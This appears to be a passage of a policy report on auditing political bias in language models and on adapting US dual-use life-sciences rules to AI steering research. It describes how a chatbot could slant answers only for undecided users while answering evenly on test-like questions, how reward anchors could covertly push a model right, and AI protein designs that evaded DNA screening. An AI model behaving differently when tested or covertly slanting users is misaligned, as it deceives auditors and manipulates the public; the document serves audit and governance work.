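n = [(0.980 + 0.419) / 0.05]² ≈ 783

The auditor needs about 783 comparisons, or 1,566 replies. Detecting a 60/40 lean would take 194 comparisons, and detecting a 52/48 lean would take about 4,900. Ties don't count, so if the judge finds no difference in a third of the pairs, the auditor has to start with about 1,175 pairs.

The formula assumes the comparisons are independent, but results from questions about the same topic are often correlated. A bias against Ronald Reagan, for example, will probably appear in all twenty requests about him and Obama. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of comparisons by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per topic and ρ measures how alike their results are. With twenty questions per topic and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 1,000 pairs in the audit by Phan and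 colleagues are equivalent to 1,000 / 2.9 ≈ 345 independent ones, too few to detect a 55/45 lean reliably. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, with nine questions per topic, would be equivalent to 750. Adding topics therefore helps more than adding questions about the same ones.

A slant that covers only a few subjects is easy to miss in an overall average. Suppose a company slants one subject area in ten, so that one side gets the better reply 75 per cent of the time there and 50 per cent elsewhere. The overall share is then 52.5 per cent, and detecting the slant takes about 3,100 comparisons spread over all subjects. Testing each area separately takes fewer comparisons, but ten tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If the auditor compensates by lowering the threshold to 0.5 per cent for each area, about 50 comparisons per area are enough, or 500 in all.

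When Blandfort and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the share of apparently neutral cases that were easier to push one way fell from 39.3 to 28.6 per cent in their stereotype test. They also repeated their original questions without trying to influence the models, and the models' choices still shifted by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average. A two-point change in an audit may therefore be noise rather than a new slant.

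### Judges that are also models

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most audits use a language model as the judge. That model may itself be biased. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three judges score a left-leaning text, a right-leaning text and a balanced one. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. If the third text really was balanced, a company that adjusted its chatbot until these judges scored it zero would end up with a chatbot that leans right.

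Comparing two replies cancels a judge's error only if the error is the same for both. *Poli-Bias* tested its judges for favouritism by hiding the countries' names, and the scores changed little. Concealing the subject is harder in a text about Obama or Reagan, whose careers would identify them even without their names.

Judge models from different companies can also disagree about which model is better. Phan and colleagues had four models score the same replies and reported that the ranking stayed the same, but their figures support this only for first place, which went to a small model they had trained, and last place, which went to the same model before training. GPT-5.5 beat Grok 4.3 on tone by 38.0 to 25.2 per cent when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but Grok 4.3 led by 29.8 to 26.8 per cent when Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

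In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them only said the issue was complex and never did what the user asked. Claude rated such pairs uneven. Both graders had the same written criteria, so they differed in how they applied them.

Human readers are also an imperfect standard. Anthropic found that two people agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 85 per cent of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time, though models could also agree because they share blind spots. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three model judges had a correlation of 0.626 with the average from three human raters on 100 replies, which means it accounted for about 39 per cent of the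 variation in the human scores. This was a hard test, because the replies came from the part of the experiment in which the judges agreed least. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that people struggled to score individual answers consistently, while model judges captured the overall trends. Model judges are therefore more reliable for measuring an average over hundreds of pairs than for assessing a complaint about one reply.

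### Pairs that do not match

A paired audit depends on the pairs being comparable, and some of the pairs Phan and colleagues chose are disputable. They paired affirmative action with meritocracy, empathy with logic, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. If a model describes Piker and Fuentes differently, that may be because the two men have said and done different things. A judge that scores for equal treatment would count an accurate difference as bias. Equal treatment can also be a form of bias, since the list of techniques includes false balance, or giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus. Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing their pairs and recalculating the scores without the disputed ones.

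The wording of the request also matters. Grok 4.3 scored 47.2 per cent for tone when asked to write a paragraph about how good or bad something is, but 7.2 per cent when asked to tell the user how good or bad it is. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6 per cent for helpfulness on "Argue that" requests, but 38.4 per cent on requests that ended with "Don't hold back!" An audit that used only one wording could have made either model look much better or worse.

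### Slants that depend on the user

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models answer political questions differently depending on who asks. They gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the user began with "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 per cent.

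The models may have shifted less to the left partly because they started on that side and had less room to move. They also seemed to assume a particular kind of user from the start. When the researchers asked them to describe the person behind an ordinary test question, they described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but these results fit the pattern in the models' answers.

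Auditors who never vary the user can therefore mistake flattery for a fixed political position. They can also miss a deliberate slant. A company could instruct its chatbot to favour one party only with users who seem undecided, and to give balanced answers to questions that look like a test. To detect this, auditors would have to pose as different kinds of ordinary users and repeat the paired questions for each. They would also need longer conversations, because most paired audits, including those by Phan and colleagues and Anthropic, score only one reply to one request.

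The language of the prompt also matters, since *Clash of Languages* found that a model's neutrality changes with it. The owner's ability to slant a model is a separate issue. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* recommends that auditors report how far and how evenly political instructions shift a model's political position, as well as its position without them.

### Models that change after the audit

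An audit of a hosted model shows only how it behaved on the day of the test. Successive releases can differ widely. On the measure used by Phan and colleagues, helpfulness was 86.8 per cent for GPT-5, 72.3 for GPT-5.1, 50.8 for GPT-5.2 and 76.3 for GPT-5.5. Those releases had new names, which signalled a change, but a company can change a system prompt without telling anyone, unless the law requires disclosure. The instructions behind Grok's "MechaHitler" posts were in use for 16 hours, so an audit at one random hour each month would have had about a 2 per cent chance of taking place while they were in use.

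Auditors can run a small set of questions every day and a full audit when the answers shift. They also need to test the product that people use. Researchers usually send their questions through a programming interface, which leaves out the website's system prompt. For Claude Opus 4.7, that prompt changed both scores by more than 11 points. If the questions are public, a company can train its model to pass them and leave its answers on other subjects slanted, so auditors have reason to keep some question pairs secret.

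### Training a model towards the middle

Subtracting the partisan direction from Llama's activations had left much of its slant in place. Phan and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-14B with LoRA, rewarding balanced and helpful replies. They took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote roughly 500 prompts to score balance and another 500 to score helpfulness.

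The helpfulness prompts asked how good or bad some position or person is, and the model earned more for fuller answers. The tone prompts simply asked the model to tell the user about a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two example answers, or anchors, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A judge placed Qwen's answer between them on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and also rated how much substance it had. The reward was

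reward = balance points × substance points

A position of 3 earns four balance points, 2 or 4 earns two, and 1 or 5 earns one. A substantial answer earns three substance points, an evasive one earns one, and a broken one earns none. The two scores are multiplied, so a balanced, substantial answer earns 12, a substantial answer with a mild slant earns 6, and a balanced but evasive answer earns only 4, which gives the model little reward for being vague.

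| Qwen3-14B | Even tone (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| After training | 61.5 | 95.1 |

After training, Qwen scored higher on both measures than any leading model in the comparison, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not used in the training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strictest of the four judges, gave the trained model 45.2 per cent for tone, still more than it gave any other model. The improvement carried over to Anthropic's paired test, where Qwen rose from 82 to 98 per cent. However, a tone score of 61.5 means that the judge still found some bias in many pairs.

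This repair is itself a form of cheap steering, and the same arithmetic can target positions other than the middle. Giving the four balance points to position 4 would reward a mild, hidden slant to the right. Someone could also leave the points alone and change the anchors. If the left anchor is at −6 on a political scale and the right anchor is at +6, the midpoint is 0. If the left anchor is a milder −2, the midpoint moves to +2, and training pulls the model to the right while the result still counts as balanced under the formula.

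This can happen by accident. When Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write the anchors, its left and right versions were hard to tell apart for 55.4 per cent of topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 wrote clearly different versions for 94 to 99 per cent. These three leading models therefore readily produce covertly slanted text when prompted, and the paper includes the prompts.

The midpoint between two parties is also not always the fairest or most accurate answer. Phan and colleagues intend their method only for contested questions and want models to keep to consensus positions elsewhere, but someone has to decide which questions are contested. As an alternative to the midpoint, they suggest the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates on policy. Language models could simulate the assembly, but what counts as neutral would then depend on who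 designs the simulated citizens.

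## How the life sciences govern dual-use research

Biologists have argued for more than twenty years about who should decide whether risky experiments are done and their results published. Grinbaum and Adomaitis borrowed their category for language models from this debate. Much of the debate concerns American rules, which apply to laboratories mainly through federal research grants. The United States government at first relied on scientists to regulate themselves. In 2011 its advisers asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for a class of experiments.

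### Seven experiments of concern

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus deadlier, even to vaccinated animals. The next year, an American team reported building poliovirus from mail-order DNA. Neither team had broken any rules. A committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, considered how to reduce the danger of such work without stopping useful science. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carries them out or publishes them in full.

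Most of that list survives in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Fink committee, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Making a pathogen resist useful antibiotics or antivirals | Making an agent resist useful treatments or preventives, or harder to detect |
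| Helping a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection | Included in the outcome above |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Making an agent's effects more harmful |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Making an agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread |
| Changing a pathogen's host range | Changing which species or tissues an agent infects |
| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | No equivalent |
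| No equivalent | Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent |
| No equivalent | Generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

The consequences of being on the list have changed far more than the list itself. Fink's committee wanted scientists to discuss listed work among themselves, mostly in universities' existing biosafety committees. It left decisions about publication to researchers and journals, and recommended a national board to advise them. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in 2004. It could make recommendations but could not forbid an experiment or a paper.

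In 2007 the board proposed defining dual-use research of concern as research that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or military equipment. "Reasonably" excludes far-fetched scenarios, and "directly" excludes findings that an attacker would have to develop much further. The definition includes knowledge, so a paper can be the dangerous product even if no virus leaves the laboratory.

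The definition depends on what people can foresee. The Australian team set out to control a pest and did not expect a deadlier virus, so a review of its plans might well have found no cause for concern. Later policies dealt with this by requiring researchers to keep reassessing their work after it began.

### The bird flu papers

The first big test came in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) gives an estimated death rate of about 60 per cent for the human H5N1 cases of the early 2000s, nearly all of them caught from birds. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main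 American funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011, the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would allow someone to repeat the work. The government hoped to give the full versions to researchers and health officials with a good reason to see them. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of experiment, but the halt lasted a year.

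The plan to withhold the details was then abandoned. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because countries with infected poultry could use the information to watch for dangerous mutations. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made clear that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also heard more about the value of the data for surveillance, and nobody had found a workable way to share the withheld details only with selected people. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised manuscript to the American journal.

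Even after the board changed its mind, six members opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. The board had reviewed the work too late to have a good option. The viruses already existed, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and reviewers and officials had read the manuscripts. Withholding the details would still have made the work harder to repeat, but it would also have kept those details from the people who monitored outbreaks.

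### From papers to grants

Over the next few years, the government moved its main checks to before experiments were funded. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the projects they funded for work that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven outcomes, similar to those in the 2026 policy. When an agency found such a project, it had to agree with the institution on a plan to reduce the risk. If that was not enough, the agency could ask that details not be published, classify the research or end the funding.

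A second policy, issued in September 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for the first review. The scientist in charge had to report the work to a committee at the institution, which reviewed it and drew up the plan for reducing its risks. Both policies covered only the same 15 agents and toxins, so they did not apply to experiments that made other viruses, including any coronavirus, more dangerous.

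In October 2014 the White House went further and paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It followed the dispute over the bird flu papers and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

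New guidance in 2017 allowed funding to resume. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework under which a department-level panel weighed the risks and benefits of proposals expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. No other federal department set up such a process. Reason (2025) reports that critics have long argued that these policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

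A disagreement over bat coronavirus research shows how much depended on definitions. The Congressional Research Service describes an NIH-funded project in which researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight coronaviruses and put them into another one called WIV1. The modified virus could infect human cells. Some people argued that the 2014 pause should have covered the work. Others replied that the researchers had not made the virus more transmissible, because the original could infect human cells too. NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither the criteria of the pause nor those of the 2017 framework.

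In May 2024 the government combined the separate rules for dual-use research and for enhanced pandemic pathogens into a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement was due by 2 September 2025 and came more than ten months late. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July 2025 that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

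### What the 2026 policy bans

The new policy is dated 20 July 2026 and became public eight days later. It covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or supplies, or damage the environment. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a focus on the possible consequences of the research.

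Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which is defined by two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of the seven outcomes in the table. The first outcome, making an agent's effects more harmful, includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or a large loss of farm trade. An information hazard, meaning harm that comes from the knowledge itself, could also qualify.

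Funders may support *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes named in the policy and to serious consequences, but only after a national review body has considered whether it falls under the ban. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Funders can ignore results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Whether a project gets funded can therefore depend on the difference between a substantial risk and a non-trivial likelihood, and the policy gives no figure for either.

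The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and for research elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. Agencies must assess the danger and the quality of local oversight before they fund other foreign research that might pose a threat.

### How a proposal is reviewed

Suppose a university team wants to study how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a new drug, using experiments that may produce resistant bacteria. Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) must decide whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to that decision in writing. Resistance to a useful drug is one of the seven outcomes, so the decision depends mainly on how likely the experiments are to produce a resistant strain and how much harm that strain could do.

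If the project may fall into either category, the investigator and an institutional review entity write a first analysis of its risks and benefits before submitting the proposal. The entity is a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. A designated official at the university certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

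The funding agency then checks the attestation and looks for risks that the university missed. If the agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and the committee produce a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiments so that they do not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and promising to do banned work in a safer laboratory is not enough. It also has to add safeguards such as restricted access to materials and stronger computer security.

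These documents go to a single independent review body for the whole government. It should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an expedited review for a declared health or agricultural emergency or for work critical to national security. The funding agency makes the final decision. The new body is more independent than an agency that reviews projects it wants to fund, but the agencies set it up, and its members include government officials as well as outside experts.

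If the team gets its grant, the university committee checks the plan at least once a year, and the investigator must keep watching for unexpected results. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the team must stop immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. A rule like this could not have prevented the mousepox result, but it could have caught it afterward.

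### Audits and penalties

Most investigators will attest that their work is not dangerous, and a system that examined only the worrying proposals would miss anyone who answered wrongly. The review body may therefore pick up to 25 per cent of these negative attestations at random each year and audit them. At the maximum rate, an investigator who files one false attestation has a one-in-four chance of an audit. The chance that at least one of k false attestations is picked is

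1 − 0.75ᵏ,

which is about 44 per cent for two and 68 per cent for four. These are upper limits. The policy sets no minimum rate, auditing a quarter of all life-science proposals would take a great deal of expert time, and an auditor may still accept a wrong answer.

The penalties are heavy enough to matter even if audits are rare. An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the whole university. Grant contracts must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This makes it easier to sue over a false certification under the False Claims Act, which prohibits obtaining federal money dishonestly. Investigators can be penalised for failing to recognise a danger as well as for hiding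 one.

This oversight depends on federal funding. An institution that receives any federal money for the life sciences must also look for risky work funded by others and report it each year. Institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to adopt similar checks, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for it. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The government concedes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation.

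### Publication and computational work

The policy leaves journals mostly free to decide what they publish. If a journal asks authors to declare such research, the authors must describe their precautions, any information restrictions attached to their funding, and the status of the review. Journals "should consider" procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors could examine such papers more strictly than others. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from HHS's preparedness office (ASPR), adds that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

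A funding agency can still influence publication indirectly. A risk mitigation plan may limit how a team shares information or require it to warn a publisher before submitting a manuscript. The team must follow the plan once the grant begins. Universities must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety of the research. These controls apply earlier than the board's intervention in 2011, when the journals already had the papers. Today the bird flu experiments would probably not get federal money, since making a virus more transmissible and changing its hosts are both on the list.

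Research done only on a computer is generally exempt. Scientists can use federal money to develop models and software, and even to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to use the computer work to make or modify a dangerous agent in the laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects.

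The exemption for computational work spares a large amount of harmless research, such as software that predicts how proteins fold, which carries no direct risk of infection. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea of an information hazard, because it also covers digital designs for dangerous agents. The author of such a design may be able to send it to someone who doesn't seek American funding and is therefore unaffected by the funding ban.

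### What is in force

The 2026 policy has replaced the 2024 one, but much of the machinery behind it has its own deadlines, counted from 20 July.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | The national review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Guidance from funding agencies to institutions, and a list of entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Guidance from the heads of departments and agencies, new terms in grants and contracts, and the institutions' review committees |

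The suspension under the 2025 executive order continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review process is in place. Under NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged stay on hold until it sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a register of new research rules with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy among future changes to watch. By then, universities could read the definition but did not yet know how NIH would apply it.

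*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 research projects paused in 2025 are still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so an accident would be unlikely to start a pandemic. Some of the paused work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous.

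### Preparedness and the danger of accidents

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that viruses will mutate whether or not anyone studies them. If scientists know in advance which changes would let a bird virus spread among people, they can watch for those changes in the wild and choose better vaccines to stockpile. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down research in the new policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

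Vague wording could also deter research that isn't banned. A scientist who cannot tell whether a project is allowed may choose a different subject, because a mistake could make the whole university lose money. Huxiu reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, worries about the uncertainty because the rules could turn out either too strict or too loose in practice.

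The government first cites the size of the possible harm. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can kill people who never agreed to the risk and would have gained little from the experiment. Officials consider some research too dangerous to justify under any circumstances, at home or abroad. In the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director presents the ban as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. ASPR argues that one clear standard will replace several complex and subjective policies, and that an independent review body will help restore public trust. The policy does not ban the development of essential medical products, including those that protect against biological weapons.

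The claim about clarity is the weakest part of this case. Replacing four policies with one makes the rules easier to find, but applying them still requires judgements about substantial risks and serious consequences. The policy is also unclear about medical benefits. It lists dangerous gain-of-function research as prohibited outright, but under a footnote, readers are supposed to weigh a contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. A team that needs drug-resistant bacteria to test a new treatment could be left unsure whether the policy prohibits its work.

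The critics' claim about preparedness is hard to test as well. The Congressional Research Service reports disagreement over whether gain-of-function experiments lead to vaccines and treatments, and some scientists think that computer models or other safer methods could provide much of the same knowledge. Good figures on the danger are also missing, because no single American database collects laboratory accidents and many reports never leave the institution where the accident happened. Some researchers conclude that the risks and benefits cannot be compared reliably, while others reply that people in other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data.

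More openness about past decisions would give both sides better evidence to argue from than predictions. In January 2026, the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended in *High Risk Research* that HHS tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of modifying potential pandemic pathogens. The new review body will have to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, with sensitive information removed. Those reports should eventually show how often it stops projects and why.

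### A drug-discovery model turned around

Two cases involve software instead of pathogens. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, describes an experiment they ran for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. The company used a model that proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally the model rewards a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease and penalises it for predicted toxicity, which steers the search towards safe medicines. For the experiment, the researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead.

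In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic. The researchers wrote that they had spent years using such software to avoid toxicity without seriously considering that someone could use it to seek toxicity. The information needed to avoid a harm was enough to aim for it, as with the language model whose reward changed sign in 2019.

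Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and anyone making a chemical weapon would still need ingredients, equipment and skill, some of which governments control. The experiment therefore shows how quickly someone can get a list of candidates, which is an early step towards a weapon. The researchers suggested offering such models through a controlled online service, setting up a hotline for reporting misuse and teaching science students about dual use.

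The American rules for dual-use biology would not have stopped the company's researchers. Most nerve agents are synthetic chemicals, not biological agents, and a similar experiment with biological agents would still have fallen outside the rules because it would have been purely computational. The researchers had to decide for themselves what to disclose.

### Managed access to protein designs

Companies that sell custom-made DNA use screening software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether AI could get past these checks. They used protein design tools to rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins so that the sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. The screening software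 missed many of the rewritten versions.

Before publishing, the team worked confidentially with the software's makers and other biosecurity experts to develop a fix. The updated tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the sequences that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers judged this from computer predictions, since they did not make the proteins. The remaining 3 per cent could still be useful to a determined attacker.

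*Science* then published the paper without the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds that material and decides who may see it. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and those who are approved must sign an agreement about its use. Microsoft provided money to keep the arrangement going.

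Managed access is close to what the advisory board wanted for the bird flu papers in 2011, when no organisation was ready to hold the withheld details and judge requests for them. It still has drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the reviewers, a researcher without a well-known employer may find it harder to get approval, and an approved user could leak the files. But other scientists can check the work, and every DNA supplier can learn from the public paper that older screening software has a weakness.

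DNA suppliers provide a further check, because a person who designs a harmful protein on a computer usually has to buy the DNA before making it, and the supplier can refuse the order. The US government is now relying more on this check. Under NIH guidance of November 2026, listed by Harvard Medical School, by 13 July 2027 researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. From 11 October 2027 the same will apply to benchtop machines that make DNA and RNA.

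## Which release and disclosure rules fit steering methods

A DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order, but nobody in AI has an equivalent role, because making a steering vector takes only a downloaded model, a graphics card and some examples. Rules for steering therefore can't simply copy the rules for pathogens. Some of the methods biologists use do suit particular kinds of steering research, but a company that slants its own chatbot needs different rules because it publishes nothing for a reviewer to read.

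### How far the comparison with pathogens goes

| What oversight relies on | Dangerous pathogens | Cheap steering |
|---|---|---|
| Physical materials | samples, DNA orders, secure laboratories | open-weight models, ordinary graphics cards |
| Few places to watch | yes | no |
| Public funding as leverage | strong over universities, weak over companies | some over universities, none over hobbyists |
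| A list of dangerous outcomes | seven, several of them measurable | no agreed list |
| Severity of harm | an outbreak could kill many people | mostly modest shifts in opinion, on present evidence |
| A way to undo publication | no | no |

Publication is irreversible in both fields, but a steering vector goes out of date faster than a virus's genome. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) built separate vectors for each of the three models they steered, because each model has its own activations. A published vector becomes less useful as people move to newer models, although anyone can keep a copy of an old model. An algorithm for building vectors stays useful for longer.

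Governments have more leverage over steering research than the low cost of steering suggests, because they fund some of it. Riedler and colleagues had grants from the European Research Council and the German Research Foundation. The US National Science Foundation supported *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), and an EU programme funded one researcher on *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing which layers to steer. These funders could make a risk review a condition of their grants. Such conditions would not cover company research such as *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026), from the electronics company Ricoh. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, provided the grant for Graham and colleagues' slanted datasets.

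A list of dangerous outcomes is harder to carry over from biology to language models. A laboratory can test whether a virus spreads between ferrets, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that a text's harm depends on its context. Calling someone a dog, for example, is an insult only in some circumstances. A covert slant is even harder to define, because each reply can look unbiased on its own.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also consider the objection that pathogens exist in nature while language models are human products. They answer that scientists also made the airborne bird flu viruses, which had not existed before. Their answer does not address how severe the harms are. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by about one percentage point, which would hardly justify rules designed to prevent a pandemic. Such rules are easier to justify for methods that remove refusals from a very capable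 model, since the model might then help with the experiments that the biology rules are meant to stop.

### An imagined steering paper under the biology rules

Suppose a university team finds a way to steer an open-weight model's political tone without making its text less fluent. The team plans to publish a paper with code, a partisan dataset and finished vectors. American biosecurity policy would exempt the project because it is computational, but a funder of AI research could borrow the policy's steps.

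Before applying for the grant, the lead researcher would declare whether the project might produce an outcome on a list. The seven categories that Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted from biology are too broad for this, because almost any improvement in text generation could make disinformation more persuasive. Narrower questions would be easier to answer honestly. Could the work make a slant harder for existing audits to find? Could it remove safeguards from a model that other people can download? Will the team measure persuasion on people and train a system to increase it? The imagined team would have to answer yes to the first question if its method hides the slant, and no to all three if it only changes tone openly.

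A second attestation, when the results are in, would catch more unexpected effects than the first. The language researchers Kaffee and colleagues surveyed discussed misuse mostly while choosing ideas and writing papers, and less often after submission. But Kaffee and colleagues add that harms are often clearer once the data or model exists. For example, Graham and colleagues moved a model's politics far to the right by training it on answers about country music, which few researchers would have predicted from the questions.

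The university would then review the project. Many universities are poorly prepared for this, because ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in experiments and pay less attention to effects on society. Only 37.5 per cent of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents felt positive about their institutions' support in preventing misuse, and 14 per cent had no access to such support. An ordinary ethics board might approve the imagined project quickly because it involves no human participants. A board with the right expertise could ask how much the vectors add to what a prompt can do, and whether the dataset would pass a commercial service's moderation check. Independent researchers have no such board, and Graham and colleagues' paper describes two of its three authors as independent.

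Institutional review works better for a persuasion reward model. Training one takes thousands of conversations with people, which are expensive and hard to arrange in secret. University researchers already need ethical approval for such experiments, so a board sees the plan before the model exists. The need for participants is steering's closest equivalent to the need for a controlled pathogen sample, but it doesn't constrain a company with millions of users, which can measure their reactions without recruiting anyone.

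In the last step, an independent body would have up to 90 days to advise the funder. It could recognise risks that the university missed, and warn companies that offer fine-tuning before a dangerous dataset appears. The body would be most useful if it saw only projects with a yes on the attestation. If it had to examine every steering paper, it would spend most of its time on harmless work and still miss authors who post their papers online without asking. A long wait for advice on the algorithm would also protect nobody, because a competent reader might reproduce the imagined paper's method in an afternoon.

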